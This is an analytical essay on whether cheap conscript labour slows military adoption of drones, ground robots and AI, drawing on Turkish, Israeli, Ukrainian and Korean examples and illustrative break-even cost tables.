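Drones could stay over remote mountains for many hours and strike without exposing a patrol. After PKK attacks killed dozens of soldiers in 2007 and 2008, the army also began to fill its commando brigades with professionals and use fewer conscripts for this fighting. Fear of casualties pushed Turkey towards both better-paid soldiers and drones. A researcher who looked only at the pay and the drones might conclude that expensive commandos had led Turkey to automate.

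Foreign restrictions on arms sales gave Turkey another reason to build its own machines. The United States imposed an arms embargo in 1975, after Turkey invaded Cyprus, and decades later refused to sell it armed drones. In 2020 Canada stopped exports of the camera used on the TB2, and Turkey switched to a domestic one.

Exports then lowered the development cost per drone. If a design costs $300 million to develop and Turkey buys 150 aircraft, the development cost is $2 million per aircraft. If foreign customers buy another 450, it falls to $500,000. Baykar, the company that makes the TB2, earns most of its revenue abroad, so the pay of Turkish conscripts has little influence on what it designs.

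### Israel: low pay and a high price for a life

Israel drafts most Jewish men for over two and a half years and most Jewish women for two. In January 2022 it raised conscripts' pay by half, to about 1,200 shekels a month for office and support jobs and about 2,450 for combat soldiers. The monthly minimum wage was 5,300 shekels.

Losing one of these soldiers can do a government enormous political damage. In 2011 Israel released 1,027 prisoners in exchange for Gilad Shalit, a conscript whom Hamas had captured five years earlier. A government willing to do that for one low-paid soldier would have bought the robot in the supply run example at almost any price. Israel's draft is the kind Vasquez has in mind, one that includes members of influential families.

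Israel developed its first surveillance drones after the war of October 1973. In under three weeks, it had lost about 100 aircraft and more than 2,600 soldiers from a population of 3.3 million. The same share of the US population at the time would have been about 170,000 people. By the end of the 1970s Israel was using the Scout, a small drone that sent live video to the ground. In 1982 its drones helped find and deceive Syrian air defences in Lebanon.

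These drones took over dangerous flights from pilots, who take years to train and could not be replaced by a plentiful supply of low-paid 18-year-olds. An embargo also mattered. France, Israel's main supplier of fighter aircraft, cut off deliveries in 1967, and Israel built up its own arms industry. Because Israel had few soldiers to equip, the industry needed foreign buyers.

The draft may even have helped Israel to automate. Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit, can choose gifted programmers from among almost all school-leavers liable for service and pay them conscript wages. A volunteer army would have to outbid technology firms for them. Cheap manpower can therefore lower the cost of developing machines as well as the cost of the work they replace.

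Israel's recent use of AI does not seem aimed at saving wages. Vision of Humanity reports that in Gaza a system called Lavender flagged about 37,000 people as potential targets for air strikes, and that analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each recommendation. At an hour per name, the work would have taken about 18 person-years, which a few dozen conscripts could have completed in several months. AI let the army select targets faster, but without any serious human check on who would be killed.

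The Gaza border shows the risk of relying on machines to reduce the number of guards. In 2021 Israel finished a barrier there, for about $1.1 billion, with sensors, cameras and remote-controlled guns. Conscript observers, mostly young women, watched the screens. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to knock out cameras and guns, broke through, and killed about fifteen of the observers at their base. Commanders had dismissed the observers' earlier warnings, so the technology wasn't the only failure. The army later said it needed about 12,000 more soldiers.

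### The jobs that people still do

All four armies use machines for some jobs and people for others that look similar.

| Army | A job machines have taken over, at least in part | A job people still do |
|---|---|---|
| China | Carrying supplies to the Motuo stations | Patrolling Himalayan borders on foot and horseback |
| India | Watching borders from the air | Carrying supplies to high mountain posts, with porters and mules |
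| Turkey | Finding and attacking militants in the mountains | Guarding barracks and villages |
| Israel | Watching the Gaza border, with observers at screens | Searching and questioning people at West Bank checkpoints |

Cheap labour could well explain some of the right-hand column. A Turkish conscript in a guard post costs his commander almost nothing and is seldom in danger, so a camera system would have to be very cheap to compete. But other jobs are hard to automate however much soldiers are paid. A soldier at a checkpoint has to talk to people and decide whom to search, and a small cargo drone loses lift in the thin air above a Himalayan glacier.

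The documented reasons for adopting autonomous systems are mostly terrain, danger, embargoes and speed. India's parliamentary defence committee comes closest to linking the cost of soldiers with a lack of machines. It treats pay as a fixed expense and warns that modern weapons must not suffer because of it. The committee worries that the army spends so much on soldiers that it has too little left for equipment, which is almost the opposite of turning down a machine because soldiers are cheap.

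## What simulations and forecasts say about AI

AI can make a machine a better buy than a soldier even if the soldier's pay stays the same. It could let one operator run several machines, keep a machine moving when its radio link breaks, reduce the skilled work of maintaining it, and do some of a headquarters' planning, translation and clerical work. Cheap manpower weakens the case for some of these savings much more than for others. Little evidence has come from the field so far, and forecasters have to guess how armies will respond.

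### Operators, links and repairs

Most drones and ground robots still need their own operator. Ground robots are especially demanding because, as Bidochko notes, they travel at no more than about 15 kilometres an hour and a single mission may need hours of uninterrupted control.

Ukraine is short of people, so it is trying to run drones and ground robots with fewer operators. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has put five bomber drones under one pilot to save manpower. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a ground robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, on a route soldiers had scanned in advance. The AI gave the crew more time to watch for mines and Russian drones during the drive, but the crew was still needed. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line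 route* (Katola, 2026) reports a claim by the manufacturer Tencore that its AI drove robots along a front-line route for 17 hours. Tencore calls this a world first, which is hard for outsiders to check.

One operator can look after five robots only if they rarely need help at the same time, because a robot that has to wait for help on an open road may not survive for long. If each robot needs help for 20 percent of the trip, and the problems are unrelated, two or more will need it at once about 26 percent of the time. If each needs help for only 5 percent of the trip, the figure falls to about 2 percent.

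Armies also lose robots when their communication links fail. Since mid-2026 Russia has used new jammers against the satellite frequencies that Ukraine's Starlink terminals rely on, and even without jamming, Starlink often can't carry continuous video from an armed ground robot. A robot that can finish its trip or turn back by itself is less likely to be stranded. AI can also reduce the number of machines an army uses up. Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI has raised the accuracy of FPV drones from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. An army that improves from 40 to 80 percent needs half as many drones and flights per hit.

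Maintenance is harder to automate, since software can identify a broken axle but can't replace it. Better diagnosis could still help an army that is short of technicians. The battalion's two technicians could keep only four of its eight robots running. If AI halved the time they spend on each robot, they could keep all eight running and free another twelve soldiers.

AI could help conscript armies most by shortening training. If AI guidance halved both the length and the cost of a robot technician's training, the training cost per useful month of service would fall from the earlier figure of $6,000 to $2,000 for a one-year conscript, and from $750 to about $350 for a long-serving volunteer. The conscript army would save $4,000 per useful month for each technician and the volunteer army only about $400, so this use of AI would favour the army with cheap, short-serving soldiers.

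### Rerunning the supply run

On the invented supply run, the robot costs $1,000 a run, including $750 for the machine and $150 for its crew, and the break-even value is $95,000. If one operator can control five robots, the crew's cost falls to $30 a run and the break-even value to $83,000. If AI instead extends the robot's life from 20 runs to 40, the machine's cost falls to $375 a run and the break-even value to $57,500.

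The table repeats the calculation for an army whose operators cost a fifth as much. It keeps the cost of the soldier who carries the load at $50, to isolate the effect of the operators' lower cost.

| Change | Break-even value, crew at $150 a run | Break-even value, crew at $30 a run |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $95,000 | $83,000 |
| One operator for five robots | $83,000 | $80,600 |
| Robot lasts twice as long | $57,500 | $45,500 |
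| Both | $45,500 | $43,100 |

Sharing an operator lowers the break-even value by $12,000 in the first army but by only $2,400 in the second. Doubling the robot's life lowers it by $37,500 in both.

On these figures, cheap manpower should slow the spread of AI that saves operators, but not of AI that saves machines. Over a robot's 20 runs, sharing an operator saves $2,400 for an army whose crew costs $150 a run, and $480 for one whose crew costs $30. A $1,000 navigation kit that only saves operators is therefore worth buying for the first army but not the second. A kit that doubles the robot's life is worth up to $15,000 to either army, because that is the price of a second robot.

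The assumption that AI would double the robot's life may be too optimistic. If broken links cause a fifth of losses and AI prevents all of them, the robot lasts 25 runs and the break-even value falls only to $80,000. To double the robot's life, AI would have to prevent half of all losses, including some from mines and enemy drones. Sharing an operator could also increase losses. If robots had to wait for help so often that they lasted only 17 runs instead of 20, the extra losses would cost slightly more than the army saved on operators.

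### Clerks, planners and the cost of software

Staff work is the easiest part of an army to automate, since it needs no new vehicle. Before the Pentagon opened its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the platform, about 500,000 of them heavily, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). They had created 100,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks for them. Officials now use the platform to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

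The number of users doesn't measure how many jobs the software has replaced. If each heavy user saved half an hour in an eight-hour day, the total would equal the work of about 31,000 full-time staff. But the Pentagon would save on pay only if it combined those half-hours and cut posts. Staff may instead use the time to write more reports.

Software can be worth buying even where clerks are cheap. Suppose a licence costs $300 a year and saves a clerk that half-hour a day, or a sixteenth of his time. For an American specialist who costs $106,000 a year, the time is worth about $6,600. For a conscript who costs $5,000, it is worth $313, so the army would just about break even. A seller could also charge the conscript army much less, because another copy costs very little to make. A robot manufacturer can't do the same, because each robot needs motors, batteries and steel.

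The political scientist Michael Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that an autonomous Reaper drone could look exactly like the remotely piloted version and differ only in its software. Training an advanced AI system takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes far less, so once someone has built the software, it can spread faster than hardware. But an army still needs the aircraft, spare parts and maintainers, who make up more than half of the people behind an American drone patrol.

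Running AI also takes computing capacity. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a conference in September 2026 that the department doesn't have enough of it, and he wants smaller models for simpler jobs. A poor army with cheap clerks might face the same shortage if it had to run its software on its own secure computers.

### A simulated war in Korea

*The Impact of Automation on Combat Effectiveness*, published in The Defence Horizon Journal, simulates a war between South and North Korea to find the best mix of people and machines. It adapts a model that ecologists use for predators and prey. Each army has uncrewed combat machines, human combatants and maintenance crews, who don't fight. Machines can destroy anything on the other side. Combatants can attack enemy combatants and maintenance crews but can't harm machines.

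After each engagement, some wounded people recover and some damaged machines return to service. The number of maintenance crews limits how many machines can return. Neither side gets reinforcements, so no group can grow beyond its starting size. The war continues until one army has nothing left. North Korea always starts with 50 machines, 100 combatants and 30 maintenance crews.

| South Korean machines | Combatants | Maintenance crews | Winner | Approximate number of engagements |
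|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | South | 175 |
| 100 | 50 | 30 | South | 25 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | North | more than 175 |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | South | 15 |

Doubling South Korea's machines shortened the simulated war from about 175 engagements to 25, and doubling its combatants as well shortened it to about 15. According to the study, a country short of soldiers should combine machines with people instead of simply replacing people.

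The third row is odd because South Korea loses despite having as many machines and combatants as the North and 20 more maintenance crews. It wins with 50 fewer combatants and 20 fewer maintenance crews. The study attributes the defeat to the cost of sustaining more people, which the model represents by limiting the size of each group. But the defeat may come from the way the model sets those limits, since extra mechanics are unlikely to make an army lose and extra combatants help when South Korea has 100 machines.

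The simulation's rules also favour machines. Infantry in the simulation can't damage them, whereas infantry in Ukraine can stop a ground robot with small-arms fire. The study acknowledges that its kill and recovery rates need better evidence. It also stresses the burden of maintenance, but in two scenarios South Korea doubles its machines without adding maintenance crews and wins quickly.

The simulation includes no prices, so it can't show whether cheap soldiers make machines a worse buy. It compares adding 50 machines with adding 50 combatants, plus some maintenance crews. If a machine costs as much as ten soldiers, an army choosing between them would compare 50 machines with 500 soldiers.

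Earlier Korean simulations that the study cites are more useful for that choice, and suggest that one uncrewed system can do the work of two to three soldiers in a single battle. If a machine replaces 2.5 soldiers but needs one operator and half of a technician's time, it frees only one person. If one operator can run five machines, each machine frees 1.8 people. The army still needs the same number of technicians, so sharing operators won't help much if technicians are scarce.

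### Does AI make people more important?

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI isn't a simple substitute for human decisions. According to a summary of their theory by Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, a decision requires data, a prediction based on it, a judgement about what to do, and an action. AI makes predictions cheaper, which makes good data and judgement more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, uses the example of a weather forecast. A model can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

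In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) expect armies that rely more on AI to depend more on people, because war often lacks the good data and clear goals that AI needs. If they are right, a large supply of cheap infantry won't help an army much with AI, which requires analysts, experienced officers and technicians. A draft might still provide some of these people cheaply, as it does for Israel's signals intelligence unit.

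*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) makes a similar argument about headquarters. AI can quickly reorganise complicated material and write clear plans, but a plan can look complete even if nobody has decided what matters most. Denzel thinks staffs now have a greater shortage of people willing to say no than of time. A commander who gets ten plausible plans instead of two may need better officers, but not necessarily more of them.

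Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that AI makes human judgement more important doesn't rule out large savings in manpower. If a headquarters replaces 20 junior analysts with AI and three experienced officers who check its work, each officer's judgement matters more, but the headquarters has 17 fewer people. The argument suggests that the savings will mostly come from routine jobs, which armies often give to their cheapest people.

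Ukrainian officials say that Avengers, an AI system for sorting military information, filters material for human judgement and doesn't replace it. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* questions how long that can last if exhausted analysts approve more recommendations than they can properly check. Ukraine's Octopus drone, by contrast, doesn't need human approval each time it intercepts an incoming drone, because people could die while it waited for approval during a mass attack. People set its rules beforehand, so their judgement still matters, but one set of rules can cover thousands of interceptions.

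AI has also moved beyond the kind of prediction Goldfarb and Lindsay described. Agents can now carry out a series of steps, including some that used to require a clerk's or planner's judgement. AI may therefore keep taking over tasks that now need human judgement. Someone still has to decide what a government wants from a war and how many deaths it will accept, but few soldiers have ever made those decisions.

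### Rulers who don't trust their soldiers

A ruler may want machines even if soldiers cost almost nothing. Horowitz argues that AI appeals to democracies because it can reduce the burden of war on the population and the danger to soldiers. Autocratic rulers don't trust their people, so they may want AI to depend less on them.

In the least-cost model, distrust would effectively raise the cost of each soldier. A guard might cost $2,000 a year, but a ruler who feared a mutiny might be willing to pay $10,000 for a machine that did the same job. Such a ruler would probably first automate the jobs where disloyalty is most dangerous, such as guarding the palace or controlling crowds in the capital, and leave conscripts to carry supplies at a distant border post.

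Horowitz describes this as an incentive and does not measure its effect. The spread of armed drones among non-democracies after China began exporting them fits the argument, but those countries may have bought drones simply because a seller became available. Rulers who use machines still need the loyalty of a smaller group of programmers, operators and technicians, who might be harder to replace than a battalion of guards. If a foreign company supplies the software, the ruler also depends on that company.

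In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) warn that autonomous weapons that replace troops could, without careful safeguards, threaten representative government. They also expect these weapons to make offensive war easier politically, because fewer of the attacker's soldiers would die. If so, a government might buy machines for wars it wouldn't otherwise fight, where they wouldn't be replacing any soldiers.

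### Cheap exports and slow armies

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think autonomous weapons will inevitably become available worldwide, because many companies will develop and sell them. Scharre (2026), a researcher on autonomous weapons, argues that affordable drones and AI are already helping smaller states and armed groups fight stronger opponents. If they are right, low military wages may not keep poor states from adopting these systems, especially for jobs, such as long-range attack, that soldiers can't do at any wage.

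Horowitz expects commercial technology to spread faster than purely military technology, because companies have their own reasons to copy and sell it. That favours the spread of AI that recognises images or finds routes. Software that coordinates a whole battle has no obvious civilian equivalent, and armies also have to protect their systems from jamming and hacking. Poor states may therefore get capable individual machines long before they can make hundreds of them work together.

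Organisation can be a bigger obstacle than money. Wyatt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no state had openly made wide use of weapons that were clearly both robotic and autonomous, even though China and the United States were spending heavily on them. They blamed the difficulty of fitting the machines into existing institutions. Steckler (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists eight bottlenecks in American military AI, including culture, bureaucracy, testing and industrial problems. The cost of soldiers isn't one of them, which suggests that rich armies with expensive soldiers can also be slow to adopt autonomous systems.

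Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that limited resources push America's adversaries to make more effective choices about military AI than those made in well-funded Western procurement. Ukraine's use of robots fits that view, although Ukraine also had a war to test them in. A poor country at peace has much less pressure to use its limited resources well.

### Three kinds of state

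The comparison below is an inference from the cost model and the earlier cases. It uses invented prices for three simplified states. In each state, the crew for one robot costs three times as much per run as the soldier who would otherwise carry the load, as in the original supply run. The robot lasts 20 runs, and repairs and the radio link cost $100 a run.

| | Ageing and rich | Populous and poor | Populous with a robot industry |
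|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier's cost per run | $500 | $10 | $50 |
| Price of a robot | $15,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Break-even value, one operator per robot | $185,000 | $87,000 | $45,000 |
| Break-even value, one operator for five robots | $65,000 | $84,600 | $33,000 |
| Tasks likely to be automated first | Watching borders, running ships, routine staff work | Surveillance, long-range attack, some staff work | Supplying remote posts, surveillance, large drone attacks |

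With one operator per robot, the ageing, rich state has the highest break-even value because its operators are expensive. It might still buy robots for dangerous jobs if it puts a high value on its soldiers' lives. Sharing operators cuts the break-even value by almost two-thirds and could also justify robots in peacetime. If a robot carried as much as three soldiers, a run would cost $1,500 with the soldiers, $2,350 with a robot that had its own crew, and $1,150 with a robot that shared an operator. This state should therefore be most interested in real autonomy, especially for repetitive jobs that keep many people on duty around the clock. Japan's small-crew frigates and South Korea's border sensors are early examples.

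For the populous, poor state, a cheaper robot matters far more than sharing operators among robots, which makes almost no difference. If the state could import the $5,000 model, its break-even value would fall from $87,000 to $37,000, even with one operator per robot. It would probably start with machines that do what its soldiers can't, such as long-range attack drones, and with cheap software for translation and paperwork. People would keep guarding barracks and carrying supplies in safe areas for much longer. In a war, danger or a shortage of recruits could change that quickly, as the British army found with its porters in East Africa.

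The populous state with a robot industry has the lowest break-even value in both rows, even though its soldiers are cheap. It could afford to lose many robots and might use them first where roads are bad or positions are remote, as China has done with cargo drones in Tibet. It would have less reason to automate safe, simple jobs, because three soldiers on an ordinary supply run would cost it $150, compared with $380 for a robot that shared an operator. The same army could therefore have huge numbers of drones and still use conscripts as gate guards.
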